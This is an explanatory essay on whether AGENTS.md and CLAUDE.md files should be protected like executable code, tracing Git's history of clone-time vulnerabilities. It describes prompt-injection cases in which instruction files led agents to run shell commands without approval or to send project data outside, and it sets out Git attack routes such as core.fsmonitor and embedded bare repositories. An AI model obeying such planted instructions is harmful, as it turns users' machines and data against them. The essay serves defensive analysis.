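# Should agent instruction files in repositories be treated as executable code?

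## What agent instruction files are and how coding agents use them

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. An agent instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is written in ordinary language and kept among a project's source files. The agent loads it for guidance on how to build and test the project and what style its maintainers want. Since the agent often has access to a shell, the text interface through which a computer accepts commands, a sentence in the file can lead it to run a command on somebody's machine. Other kinds of project files have been able to cause commands to run for decades, and toolmakers have added protections around some of them. Whether instruction files should get the same protections depends first on what an agent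 does with them.

A repository is a project's folder of files together with the history of their changes, which most projects keep with a program called Git. To clone a repository is to copy it, history included, onto one's own machine. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a repository. The maintainers can discuss, accept or refuse it. An instruction file may therefore come from a stranger when the user clones a stranger's repository or when a stranger opens a pull request on the user's own.

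### The agent loop

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has tools for acting on its surroundings. Around the model sits an ordinary program, the harness. With the loading of context set out as a step of its own, their loop goes like this:

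1. The harness assembles the context: the user's request, a list of available tools and the text of any instruction files.
2. The model replies, either with a finished answer or with a request to use a tool, for instance to run a shell command.
3. The harness may ask the user for permission, if the tool counts as sensitive.
4. The harness runs the tool.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model's reply marks the task as complete.

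The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. An instruction file influences what the model asks for at step 2, while the harness checks permissions at step 3. That check is optional. As Robbes and colleagues describe it, a developer can allow every use of a tool, decide case by case, or forbid the tool, and allowing everything is attractive because the agent can work alone while the developer does something else. They add that some agents use little more than the shell, because it already gives access to the compiler, the tests and Git.

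### What an instruction file looks like

The format has no required fields. AGENTS.md, the format's own website, describes it as standard Markdown, the light markup that programmers use for documentation, and suggests sections on build and test commands, code style and security. A very short file might be:

```
# Notes for coding agents

Run `npm test` before you propose a change.
Indent with two spaces.
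```

Both rules look harmless, but the indentation rule affects only the text the model writes, while the testing rule leads the agent to run a command. That command, `npm test`, runs whatever the project has defined as its tests in another file, which someone reading the instruction file does not see. Getting agents to run commands is a large part of the format's purpose. According to the AGENTS.md website, if a file lists tests, the agent will try to run the relevant checks and fix failures before it finishes.

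### Where AGENTS.md came from, and which tools read it

By the spring of 2025 nearly every coding agent had its own name for its instruction file. The makers of one agent, Amp, wanted a shared name, and in May Amp's *AGENT.md* proposed the singular AGENT.md. The same month, OpenAI launched Codex with support for the plural, AGENTS.md. Amp agreed to switch to the plural if OpenAI obtained the matching web domain, which it did, according to Amp's *From AGENT.md to AGENTS.md*. GitHub, another large vendor, added support at the end of August (*Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025).

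Accounts of the origin of AGENTS.md differ slightly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) dates the release to August 2025 and credits OpenAI, whereas Sawers (2025), in *The rise of Agents.md*, credits Sourcegraph, the company then behind Amp. Both can be roughly right, because the file name was in use by May and the shared format, with its own repository, followed in the summer. Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* dates the repository's first recorded change (commit) to 19 August. In December 2025 OpenAI donated the format to the foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and has maintained it since.

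AGENTS.md was adopted quickly. The security company Socket reported more than 20,000 open-source repositories using it in its first months, and the foundation gave a figure of 60,000 projects in December. The website still shows "over 60k", a figure that is now a year old and probably low. CLAUDE.md was more common for a while. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 and found about 110,000 matches for CLAUDE.md, 45,300 for Copilot's own instruction file and 37,500 for AGENTS.md. Those are counts of files, and one repository can hold many. OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files at one point.

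Claude Code was a notable exception among coding agents because it did not read AGENTS.md directly until 18 September 2026, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Support reached sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and similar services on 23 September. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only in a project that has no CLAUDE.md. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) had already listed it among the adopters in July 2026, which was premature unless she was counting the workaround in which a CLAUDE.md pulls in the text of an AGENTS.md.

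The table below lists the main repository files that each tool reads. It is based on the vendors' documentation, mainly OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions*.

| Tool | Instruction files it reads from a repository |
|---|---|
| Codex | AGENTS.override.md, otherwise AGENTS.md, otherwise any fallback names the user has set |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md and the rules folder; AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md |
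| Copilot cloud agent | copilot-instructions.md, path-specific instruction files, and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md |
| Copilot code review on GitHub | copilot-instructions.md and path-specific instruction files |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | GEMINI.md; AGENTS.md if a settings file names it |
| Amp | AGENTS.md, and the older AGENT.md |

Different agents can thus get different guidance from the same repository. Adding a CLAUDE.md to a project that had only an AGENTS.md changes the instructions every Claude Code user on that project gets by default, even if AGENTS.md stays the same. A maintainer may therefore carefully review an AGENTS.md that a colleague's agent never loads.

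### How the text reaches the model

Codex assembles its instructions once, at the start of a run. It reads the user's personal file first, then goes folder by folder from the project root down to the folder where the user launched it, taking at most one file from each. It joins the texts in that order and stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default.

Claude Code works a little differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, it launches with the CLAUDE.md files from the working folder and every folder above it. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the model reads or edits a file in that subfolder, and then prints the path of the CLAUDE.md in the terminal. Amp works in much the same way. New instructions can therefore enter halfway through a session, after the user has stopped paying attention, just because the agent opened a file in the same folder.

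A model's prompt usually begins with a system message, which holds the general rules set by the agent's maker, followed by the user's requests. Codex and Claude Code both keep the instruction file out of the system message. InfoQ (2026), summarising OpenAI's account of the Codex loop, places AGENTS.md in the part of the prompt called the input, along with details of the local environment. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt. Text from whoever wrote the file therefore reaches the model through the same channel as the user's own requests.

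The text in the model's context can differ from the file on disk. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments, which Markdown viewers hide, before it loads a CLAUDE.md, but the comments are included if the model opens the file with its reading tool. In a long session, Claude Code compresses the conversation to save space and then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, which would bring in any edits made since the file was last loaded.

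When instruction files conflict, the AGENTS.md rule gives priority to the file closest to the code being edited, and the user's chat messages override everything. GitHub documents the same nearest-file rule for Copilot. But the harness settles a conflict for certain only when it leaves a file out, as Codex does with an AGENTS.md that has an override file beside it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the model behaves. In Codex, the nearer file has priority because its text comes later in the prompt, but the earlier text stays in the prompt too. Claude Code also joins its files from the outermost folder inwards, and Anthropic warns that the model "may pick one arbitrarily" when two instructions contradict each other. GitHub defines no general order for Copilot's command-line version and advises users to avoid conflicts.

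A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, and Claude Code inserts their contents alongside it. Imported files can import others, to a depth of four. Gemini CLI has a similar feature, which Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* recommends for breaking up long files. A ten-line instruction file may so bring in several hundred lines from elsewhere in the repository. When a project's file imports files from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists them in a dialog and asks for approval, once per project. Anthropic says the dialog protects against files that other people commit to a shared project. Imports from inside the folder don't trigger the dialog, although other people commit those files too.

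### Instruction files and settings files

Many repositories also hold project settings files, which are structured files that the agent's program applies directly, whatever the model decides. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow it strictly, whereas the program enforces the settings. Anthropic's *Jelajahi direktori .claude*, the Indonesian edition of a guide to the folder where Claude Code keeps its project files, includes a sample settings file that lets test commands run without a permission prompt, blocks a dangerous form of deletion and runs a code formatter after every edit. The formatter is an example of a hook, a command that a program runs automatically at a set event. Anthropic advises anyone who needs something to happen every time to write a hook instead of an instruction in CLAUDE.md.

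Google's security staff have proposed a wider map. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, sort the files that matter to a coding agent's security by their role:

- *What executes* covers project automation that can trigger commands when somebody opens a project, starts a debugger or rebuilds a container.
- *What instructs* covers the persistent instruction files.
- *What connects* covers runtime definitions such as permissions, hooks, external addresses and MCP servers, which are helpers that give an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol.
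- *What extends* covers extensions, which bring third-party code into the editor.

The post also advertises Google's own scanning service, but the grouping doesn't depend on it. Project settings files fall mostly under executing and connecting, and their vulnerabilities have a separate history that is best discussed with the prompts that ask a user to trust a folder. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md fall under instructing. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra argue that these files can be dangerous without exploit code, since an agent may carry out an instruction as a preliminary step to its task even though no developer has reviewed it. This group differs from the files that execute only in that a model reads the text and chooses whether to follow it. The dispute is mainly about how much protection that choice provides.

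The line between instructions and executable code is also not always clear. Claude Code's skills, which are reusable instructions in Markdown, mostly work as instruction files. But a skill can also contain a specially marked line that Claude Code runs as a shell command, inserting the output into the prompt before the model sees any of it. The .md extension therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will read a file's text before the shell runs part of it.

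### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if its user had written it. In the standard case, the text appears somewhere a coding agent has no reason to take instructions from, such as a web page or a comment on a bug report, so a model can in principle learn to treat instructions there as suspect.

Instruction files are an awkward case because agents are meant to follow them. The line "Run this script before the tests" is ordinary guidance if a maintainer wrote it, but it may be an attack if a stranger did. Telling which it is depends on knowing who wrote the line and whether the user has reason to trust that person, and the text the model receives includes neither fact. Researchers have tested how agents respond to hostile instruction files, and a separate section covers the results.

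### What real instruction files contain, and how often they change

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, took 100 popular open-source repositories in January 2026, 39 with an AGENTS.md and 61 with a CLAUDE.md, and looked for common faults. The faults that interested them concern quality, not security. Forty-two of the files ran past 200 lines, the length that Anthropic recommends as a ceiling, and the longest had 1,477. A language model flagged 62 files for restating style rules that automatic checkers already enforce, and one of the researchers confirmed 58 of those by hand. Sixteen files held instructions that contradicted each other, which matters more than it might seem, given how loosely the tools resolve conflicts.

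Dos Santos and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of CLAUDE.md files. One, by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, found that the files were mostly action-oriented, with build and run commands, testing instructions and implementation guidance. The other found that the most common sections covered architecture, development rules and testing. It is therefore normal for these files to name commands, and a protection that treated any command as suspicious would flag nearly every file.

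How often the files change matters for any scheme that asks users to approve them again after each edit. The 100 files had 760 commits in total, an average of 7.6 each, but the number varied widely. Twenty-four files had not changed since they were added, although their projects continued to receive commits, more than 1,500 each in two cases. Another 31 files had between 11 and 20 commits each. The sample consists of the most-starred projects on GitHub, so less active repositories may well see fewer edits.

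The same study includes data on review, although it collected them for another purpose. It traced the commits to 383 pull requests and searched those for discussion of the instruction file, excluding threads with only bot messages, threads where people talked only to bots, and threads that never engaged with the file. Seventeen remained, and only two of them dealt with problems in the file's content. People in these well-staffed projects rarely discussed changes to the instruction file, though they may have read them, since maintainers approve many sound edits without comment.

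## What it means for a file to be executable

Maintainers who would read every line of a changed build script may skim a changed AGENTS.md, because only the script looks like something a computer runs. On Unix systems, "executable" has a narrow technical meaning. It describes a file with a permission setting that lets a user run it directly. This setting is a poor guide to danger, because a user can run a script without it by passing the script to an interpreter, and a configuration file without it can contain a command that another program will run. Deciding whether an instruction file is executable requires at least three senses of the word.

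### Three senses

- A *program* consists of instructions that a machine or an interpreter carries out. Compiled applications and shell scripts are programs.
- *Command-naming data* is a file that a program reads for its settings, where one of the settings is a command for that program to run. Git's fsmonitor setting, which can name a helper for Git to start, is an example.
- *Steering text* is ordinary language that leads a model with tool access to choose a command.

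The files that Claude Code reads from a project include all three kinds. Anthropic's documentation describes workflow files as JavaScript that the agent's runtime executes, so they are programs. .mcp.json is command-naming data because it can hold the command that starts a local MCP server. CLAUDE.md is steering text, at least when the model that reads it has tools.

### What separates them

A shell script does much the same thing each time it runs on the same machine, and a hook runs whenever its event occurs. Steering text is less predictable because it works through a model that may not follow it. Anthropic warns that exceeding its recommended length for a CLAUDE.md file "may reduce adherence". *doc: add AGENTS.md* (Sjors, 2025) proposed a short instruction file for Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, that included a request for agents to name themselves in their commit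 messages. Sjors reported that, in his experience, an agent "usually" picked up the instruction and followed it.

Programs and settings files also have a fixed grammar. The designer of a settings format has to decide which fields can hold a command, so a checker can find those fields and blank them or show them to the user. An instruction file has no such fields. A search of an AGENTS.md will find `npm test`, but a sentence like "make sure the test database is up to date" contains no command, and an agent might run several to comply with it. Even in a settings file, though, finding a command doesn't show whether it is safe, and `npm test` is as uninformative there as in an AGENTS.md.

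The senses differ little in authority, since the command normally runs under the user's own account, with access to the user's files and passwords. They differ more in how the file's author gets to use that account. A user who starts a program intends to run it, but one who asks Git which files have changed only wants a list, and Git starts the named helper to produce it. With steering text, the user has given the agent a task and some freedom to use tools, and the file's author exploits both.

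Finally, the set-up, more than the kind of file, determines whether the user gets to decide anything between the file's arrival and the command. An editor can require the user's approval before it applies a project's settings, and an agent's harness can require it before running a command, but either can also proceed without it.

### Hard cases

| Case | Sense in which the file is executable | Does the user decide before a command runs? |
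|---|---|---|
| README with a command that a person copies | None | Yes, by pasting the command |
| Makefile | Program | Yes, by running `make` |
| Editor task that starts when a folder opens | Command-naming data | Only if the editor asks |
| Instruction file, agent with no tools | None | No command can run |
| Same file, agent that needs no approval | Steering text | No |

A Makefile is a list of build recipes, most of them shell commands, for a program called `make`. It could also be classed as data that names commands, since `make` passes the recipes to a shell, but the distinction matters little here. Although a Makefile is about as executable as a text file gets, cloning the repository or opening its folder does not normally run it. An editor task set to run when the folder is opened may be a single line in a settings file that few people ever open, yet it runs when a user who only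 wants to look at the code opens the folder. If only one of the two needs a special safeguard, it is the task, because the user never decided to run it. Being executable is therefore not enough to call for protection, and the argument about instruction files has to be about what runs without the user's decision.

An agent can act on a repository's instructions before a person has considered them. The *CONTRIBUTING.md* of systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, asks people to run the test suite locally before they open a pull request. The project's *AGENTS.md* gives agents the exact command for running a test and forbids them to invent build commands. The two requests are nearly the same, but a person who follows the first knows that a test suite is about to run and can inspect it or ask a colleague beforehand. If an agent follows the second, its user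 may find out only when the output appears in the terminal. The difference can be small in practice, because people often paste commands they do not understand. If the agent also reads the README, that file steers the agent too, even though its text has not changed.

The last two rows of the table describe the same file with different readers. Anthropic's guide includes a sample code reviewer, a secondary agent limited to tools for reading and searching files. A sentence in CLAUDE.md can influence what that reviewer writes, but the reviewer has no shell in which to run a command. An agent with a shell and standing permission to use it can act on the same sentence at once. The file can be dangerous even though its effect depends on the agent that reads it. A hook also does nothing on a machine without the program that reads it, and people still guard against malicious hooks. The dependence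 on a reader matters in practice because whoever reviews the file usually cannot know which agents will load it, or with what permissions.

Many sessions fall between those two rows, because the agent asks before running some commands but not others. When it asks, the instruction file is rather like a README, except that the agent copies the command and the user approves it. Even then, the user sees the proposed command but may not see the sentence that led to it.

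The word "command" is a little too narrow if it means only shell commands. *When Your Repo Starts Talking* (Abutbul, 2025) reports a demonstration in which an AGENTS.md led the chat assistant in VS Code, a widely used code editor, to send internal project data to an outside address using an email tool. From here on, a command is best understood as any action an agent takes through a tool, whether or not it involves a shell.

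### Two projects that rely on agents' obedience

Evidence that text can produce actions comes from harmless uses as well as hostile files. In 2026 two Linux projects began to rely on this effect to identify contributions that an agent had written and nobody had checked.

Churchill (2026) gives the fuller account in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, an article on the blog of a company that runs its own agents. Josephine Pfeiffer, a maintainer of NetworkManager, which manages network connections on Linux, added a line to the project's AGENTS.md requiring any bot that writes a commit message, merge request description or review reply to include the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief. Hardly anyone would otherwise use that word when discussing network software, so the project's automated checks can search each submission for it.

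The systemd maintainers mark agents' changes differently. Under a rule in their AGENTS.md, an agent that modifies source code must also add a note at the top of the README. The contributor has to delete the note by hand to confirm that they reviewed the change, so if a pull request still contains it, probably no human has reviewed the change. The rule first appeared in the second release candidate of systemd 262. In *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, Whittaker (2026) reports the final release on 22 September and calls the note a canary for AI contributions without proper human review. A Russian news post, *systemd 262* (2026), describes the purpose slightly differently, as attributing agents' changes correctly. Neither project bans AI help. On its website, systemd makes authors responsible for due diligence on what they submit, and a leftover note is a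 quick sign to maintainers that an author has skipped it.

A contributor asks an agent on their machine to fix a bug. The agent fixes it, then edits another file the contributor never mentioned, because a maintainer they have never met told it to in the repository's instruction file. The agent needs no shell command to do this, and the edit is harmless and easy to undo. But a hostile author would influence the agent in the same way.

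Churchill overstates the case when he calls obedience to the instructions file the only thing about a coding agent "you can truly rely on", and he gives no figures for how many agents comply. Sjors wrote only that they "usually" do. The systemd project replaced its earlier CLAUDE.md with an AGENTS.md in version 260. Briefly's *systemd 260 kills sysv tells ai not to misbehave* quotes The Register's response, which cited agents' long history of ignoring instructions and compared the file to King Canute ordering the tide not to rise.

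The canaries are useful even if some agents disobey them. If an agent ignores the rule, the maintainers are no worse off than before they wrote it, and if half the agents comply, the maintainers catch many careless patches. A contributor can also remove the mark on purpose, as Sjors concedes about his own proposal. An attacker doesn't need every agent to comply either. A file that works on one agent in twenty is useless as a build script, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can put it in front of a thousand users and loses little from each failure.

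### Guidance and enforcement

Toolmakers separate guidance that the model reads from settings that the program enforces, as Anthropic does with CLAUDE.md and the project settings file. In *AGENTS.md speaks UNIX, and you should too*, a post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, Hurier similarly divides the work between Unix, which gives agents their tools, and AGENTS.md, which covers where to edit, how to check the work and what to preserve.

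The distinction is accurate, and it is useful to someone who writes the file and wants the agent to obey it. It doesn't reassure someone who has just cloned a stranger's repository and worries that the agent will follow an instruction it should refuse, because a model that isn't certain to comply may still be unlikely to refuse.

Two security companies go further and argue that the difference hardly matters to the victim. Mindgard's *Agent Instructions As Execution Paths* describes a weakness in Kilo, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. An AGENTS.md file in the repository led the agent to run a shell command after the user had typed only a greeting. The command ran with the user's full privileges and without the user's approval. Mindgard found the weakness in December 2025. When it published its account in May 2026, Kilo's makers had acknowledged the problem but had not clearly said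 that they had fixed it. Abutbul makes a similar point about VS Code's chat, which added the contents of AGENTS.md to every request by default, so the agent treated as policy what a developer would read as documentation.

Both companies have an interest in raising the alarm, but they are right about the harm. Stolen access keys do the same damage whether a model or a parser chose the command. Mindgard's explanation of what is new is weaker. It contrasts instruction files with traditional configuration files, which it says follow strict schemas and "do not directly trigger arbitrary execution", but many configuration files do, including Git's. Correcting this helps Mindgard's case, because it means instruction files resemble older kinds of files whose dangers toolmakers have already had to face.

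The difference does matter to anyone building a defence. A program that stops reading a command from a settings field closes that route for every user at once, but if a harness withholds AGENTS.md, the agent still reads other text that can steer it. Churchill therefore wants permissions decided below the model, "at the tool boundary", in code that the file cannot affect. Nothing the agent reads can then give it more permissions.

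But enforcement protects the user only if the user controls what the program enforces. Claude Code's project settings file normally travels with the repository. According to Anthropic, it overrides the user's global settings, and its list of commands that can run without a permission prompt adds to the user's list. Command-line flags and an organisation's centrally managed settings take precedence over it. In a stranger's repository, the settings file could therefore be more dangerous than the instruction file. The two could also work together, with the settings permitting a command and the instructions leading the model to request it.

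### The argument for inheriting protections

The case for treating instruction files like other files that can run commands has three premises:

1. A repository file that can cause commands to run without a separate decision by the user should stay inert until the user approves it.
2. Instruction files can cause commands to run in this way.
3. The protections that already exist for such files would reduce the harm from instruction files at an acceptable cost.

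Therefore, instruction files should inherit those protections.

The first two premises are enough to show that an instruction file should wait for approval. The third supports using the existing mechanisms. Someone who rejects the third premise could still want another defence, such as a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach.

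The principle that such files should stay inert rests on the idea that copying or viewing a project is not consent to run it. But the principle is hard to limit once a model reads the project. An agent that needs no approval reads source comments, READMEs and test output, and a sentence in any of them might lead it to run a command. The file's name may matter little. OpenStack's *Agentic Coding* describes how the developers of Nova, a component of the OpenStack cloud computing project, put binding conventions in ordinary prose, which agents find by exploring the files, and keep the agent files short so that they mostly point elsewhere. If everything that can cause a command must stay inert, the agent cannot read the project at all. A defender can restrict the principle to files that the harness loads automatically as instructions, but must then explain why a sentence deserves a safeguard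 in AGENTS.md and none in the document that the agent opens ten seconds later.

Kilo seems to establish the second premise on its own, and the AGENTS.md website tells maintainers to expect agents to run the checks they list. One objection is that the file itself causes nothing. The model requests the command, the harness runs it, and the user has chosen settings that let it run without approval. Without that standing permission, the file's commands would only be suggestions. On this view, the user made a decision by letting the agent work unattended, and the remedy is to change the permissions rather than the file. The objection has some force because it identifies the one component that can reliably stop a command. But it would also exempt data that names commands from being treated as executable, since such data does nothing until another program acts on it. It is also not obvious that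 someone who lets an agent run tests without asking has agreed to let whoever wrote the repository choose what the agent runs. The disagreement is about what a user delegates when they start an agent, and testing the software cannot settle that.

The claim about existing protections is more practical, and perhaps the easiest to doubt. The prompts and approval records already exist, so toolmakers would only have to extend them to a few more file names. But approval only works if users can judge what they are approving. A prompt can show the single command named in a settings file, but for an AGENTS.md it has to show prose, sometimes hundreds of lines of it. Churchill observes that a poisoned file "reads exactly like a legitimate one" until the agent has acted. Users who cannot tell the two apart may approve everything out of habit, in which case the prompt takes up their time and gives them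 very little protection.

Withholding a good file also causes problems. An agent that works on systemd without its AGENTS.md doesn't know the project's test command and may invent one, which the maintainers were trying to prevent. It also leaves no note in the README, so the patch looks to the maintainers as though a person had reviewed it. The maintainers wrote the canary to catch hurried contributors, who are probably also the least likely to stop and approve an instruction file.

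## Git configuration and the rule that cloning must not run code

Long before coding agents existed, Git's developers had to decide what a stranger's repository may do on the machine of someone who copies it. A repository on disk consists of the working files, which are the project itself, and a folder called .git, which holds the history and Git's records for that copy, including a configuration file and a place for hooks. `git clone` fetches the history, recreates the working files from it and builds a new .git folder with fresh configuration. It does not copy the sender's configuration or hooks.

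According to the security note in Git's documentation, some configuration options and hook files can make Git run arbitrary shell commands. A clone copies neither, so it is "generally safe" to clone a repository with untrusted content and read its history. The same note warns against running Git in a .git folder that itself came from an untrusted source, because Git will run the commands it finds there as usual. A zip archive can carry such a folder, so running Git in an unzipped project can be dangerous even if the same project is safe to clone.

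Git's rule that cloning must not run code doesn't cover what happens when the user runs the project's code. It also doesn't cover the contents of working files, and AGENTS.md is a working file that a clone delivers like any other. If an agent follows a hostile AGENTS.md, the rule still holds, because Git ran nothing. But many users have come to expect that a fresh clone is also safe to open and browse, and the agent breaks that expectation.

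### How a setting becomes a command

Checking every file for changes is slow in a large project, so Git 2.16, released in January 2018, let users name a helper that reports which files may have changed. Git's documentation describes the value of this setting, core.fsmonitor, as the pathname of a hook command. (Windows and macOS now also have a built-in monitor that needs no helper.) The value is stored as text, like the user's email address, which can be in the same file. It becomes a command because Git has the operating system run it, under the user's account, whenever Git needs the list of changed files.

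Git runs the helper often to get that list. In March 2022 the security researcher justinsteven reported in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* that Git runs it when a user checks a project's status or adds, commits or checks out files. An ordinary hook runs only at its own event and, on Unix, only if the file has permission to execute. The fsmonitor setting has neither restriction. Many programs also run `git status` automatically. Editors do so to mark changed files, and shell prompts do so to display the current branch, so a user could start the helper by opening a folder. The report found the problem in VS Code, Visual Studio, the JetBrains editors, GitHub's Atom and several shell prompts. Two researchers at SonarSource, Thomas Chauchefoin and Paul Gerste, had independently identified the same setting.

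Some editor vendors argued that Git should change, because running it on an untrustworthy repository ought to be harmless. justinsteven thought the vulnerable component was the tool that ran Git unasked over a stranger's .git folder, and got a strong sense from talks with Git's security team that they agreed. VS Code and JetBrains eventually kept Git switched off until the user trusted the folder, while the fish shell overrode this one setting whenever it ran Git itself. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) describes a more recent version of the problem, in which coding agents run Git at startup and so apply a repository's Git configuration before the model has done anything.

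### Two early breaches

The rule fails if a sender can get a file into the receiver's .git folder during a clone, because that file can be a hook or contain settings. Git's developers treat every such case as a vulnerability, and each gets a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Before the fix for CVE-2014-9390, Git refused to create project files inside a folder named .git but did not block variant spellings such as .GIT. File systems on Windows and macOS usually ignore capitalisation, and some on macOS also ignore certain Unicode characters, so a file under a variant spelling could end up in the real .git folder. The fix blocked these variants. As justinsteven points out, this closed one way into the folder but did not limit what the folder's contents could do.

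CVE-2018-11235 was a vulnerability in how Git handled submodules, which are separate repositories that a project includes at fixed versions. A recursive clone fetches the project and its submodules together. A file in the project lists each submodule's name, which Git used in choosing where to store the submodule's data. Git did not check the name for path elements, which could lead out of the intended folder to files that the project supplied. Those files could include hooks, and the recursive clone ran them. Git's developers fixed this by rejecting such names. Git still ran hooks during a recursive clone and still built parts of the .git folder from values that the sender had chosen, and both behaviors would matter again.

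### From ownership to embedded repositories

Git added the ownership check because of a flaw that did not involve cloning. When a user runs Git in a folder that has no .git, Git searches the folders above it. Git treated any .git it found there as the user's own, though on a shared machine someone else could have created it. NVD's *CVE-2022-24765*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how another user on Windows could create a .git folder at the top of a drive. People with a popular Git add-on for PowerShell were then vulnerable as soon as they started PowerShell.

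The fix came out in April 2022 with Git 2.35.2. According to GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced*, Git now stops searching when it reaches a folder the current user does not own, and users can list exceptions in a new setting, safe.directory. By default, Git will not parse the configuration of a repository that somebody else owns.

Three months later the check needed a repair. OSV's *CVE-2022-29187* (2022), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the example of an administrator working in a shared temporary folder. The administrator's account owns the folder, but other people can write to it, so an attacker could create a repository there. The original check looked at who owned the surrounding folder, and the new version also looked at who owned the .git folder inside. In 2024 Steinhardt, a Git developer, extended the check to clones made from another user's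 repository on the same machine (CVE-2024-32020). In February 2026, Ubuntu's *USN-5376-4* (2026) corrected the Linux distribution's version of the 2022 fix, which had prevented users from setting the new option on the command line.

Embedded bare repositories were a different problem. A bare repository has the contents of a .git folder but no working files around it, and servers commonly store projects in this form. Because it can have any name, Git's ban on files inside .git doesn't cover a bare repository saved in a subfolder of an ordinary project, and a clone delivers it with the rest of the working files. If the user then enters that subfolder and runs Git, or has a shell prompt that does so, Git applies the embedded configuration. Cloning has still left the sender's own .git folder behind, as the rule requires, but that doesn't protect the user.

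The researcher wtm described a version of this in 2019, and justinsteven reported it to Git's security team in September 2021. Git 2.38, released in October 2022, added a setting called safe.bareRepository. When it is set to "explicit", Git uses a bare repository only if the user names it. A repository can't override this, because Git reads the setting only from protected configuration, which consists of the system's configuration files, the user's own configuration files and the command line. Git's developers chose those places because an attacker who controls any of them can already do plenty of harm without Git.

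But the default remained "all", so most users got no protection. In April 2026, Schindelin proposed changing it in Git 3.0, arguing that it was all too easy to trick a user into cloning such a repository (*safe.bareRepository*, 2026). Git's source code now includes the new default, but it takes effect only when a switch for breaking changes is turned on. Git's compatibility policy generally reserves such changes for major releases, and the two it lists came out in 2008 and 2014. In November 2026 the newest version was still 2.56.1, so an ordinary installation still accepted embedded bare repositories more than five years after the report.

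### The dispute of April 2022

Within a day or so of the ownership check's release, Maitin-Shepard (2022) objected on Git's mailing list, in *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765*, that owning a folder doesn't make it trustworthy. A user's account may own files that a stranger wrote if the user unpacked them from an archive, fetched them with another version control system or mounted them from a remote machine. He proposed a safe mode, ideally on by default, in which Git would run a command named in the configuration only if the user had allowed that command or had listed the repository as safe. He also worried that the fix would make people think automatic `git status` was now safe, when "given how most users do things, it is probably not".

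Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason, a Git developer, thought the cases on Maitin-Shepard's list lay outside the CVE, which was about Git picking up another user's folder on a shared machine. In the listed cases, the users had in some way put the folder there themselves. Bjarmason agreed that the fix had a fault, but his criticism of it is more useful for instruction files than Maitin-Shepard's.

Bjarmason objected that the check is all or nothing. Suppose a team works in a shared repository owned by another account. Each member must add it to safe.directory before Git will work there, even if its configuration names no command. That exception also covers any later change to the configuration, so if someone adds a hostile helper, Git runs it without warning. Bjarmason preferred an error only when Git encountered a setting that can run commands. Members of the harmless repository would then never have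 to opt in, so Git would raise an error if it encountered a helper added later, and the error could name the setting responsible.

As Maitin-Shepard understood it, the argument for the broader check was that it reduced the risk of another multi-user vulnerability. A narrow check works only with a complete list of the dangerous settings, and Git's developers had already discussed how hard such a list is to compile. In *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, Nieder (2017) had proposed that Git respect only a list of safe settings in a repository's configuration. Jeff King, another Git developer, replied that "a ton of config options" can lead to arbitrary commands, and that developers would probably miss one if they had to mark each unsafe option. He thought a list of safe options was better, but that some innocent-looking option might still help an attacker, and that disabling options by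 default would affect many people.

Bjarmason was less concerned and expected developers to be much more careful about adding such options in future. He suggested that worried users disable core.fsmonitor themselves. Maitin-Shepard replied that disabling that option dealt only with the one known danger, not with any that people might find later.

Their long-term aims were similar. Maitin-Shepard pointed out that direnv, which loads settings when a user enters a folder, and the text editor Emacs face the same decision and handle it with a list of what the user has allowed. He knew of no tool that trusted files because of who owned them. Bjarmason (2022) replied that Git was "on the wrong path with considering ownership of the config at all". He had argued for something like Emacs's approvals for years and hinted that somebody should write it, but it was a larger change, and he saw nothing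 wrong with a smaller measure in the meantime. The interim ownership check is still in place four and a half years later.

### Recursive clones since 2024

Three other flaws broke the clone rule through submodules, as the 2018 one did. Each let a malicious project put its own hooks into a .git folder, or make Git use hooks from somewhere else, so that code ran during a recursive clone. All three involve a symbolic link, a file that redirects the system to another location, and two of them depend on it.

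| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-32002 | A submodule's path leads to a place among the working files | Refuse submodule paths that contain symbolic links |
| CVE-2025-48384 | A path reads back from the configuration file exactly as Git wrote it | Quote values that end in a carriage return |
| CVE-2026-111760 | A path that passes the safety check reaches the disk under the same name | Refuse extremely long paths |

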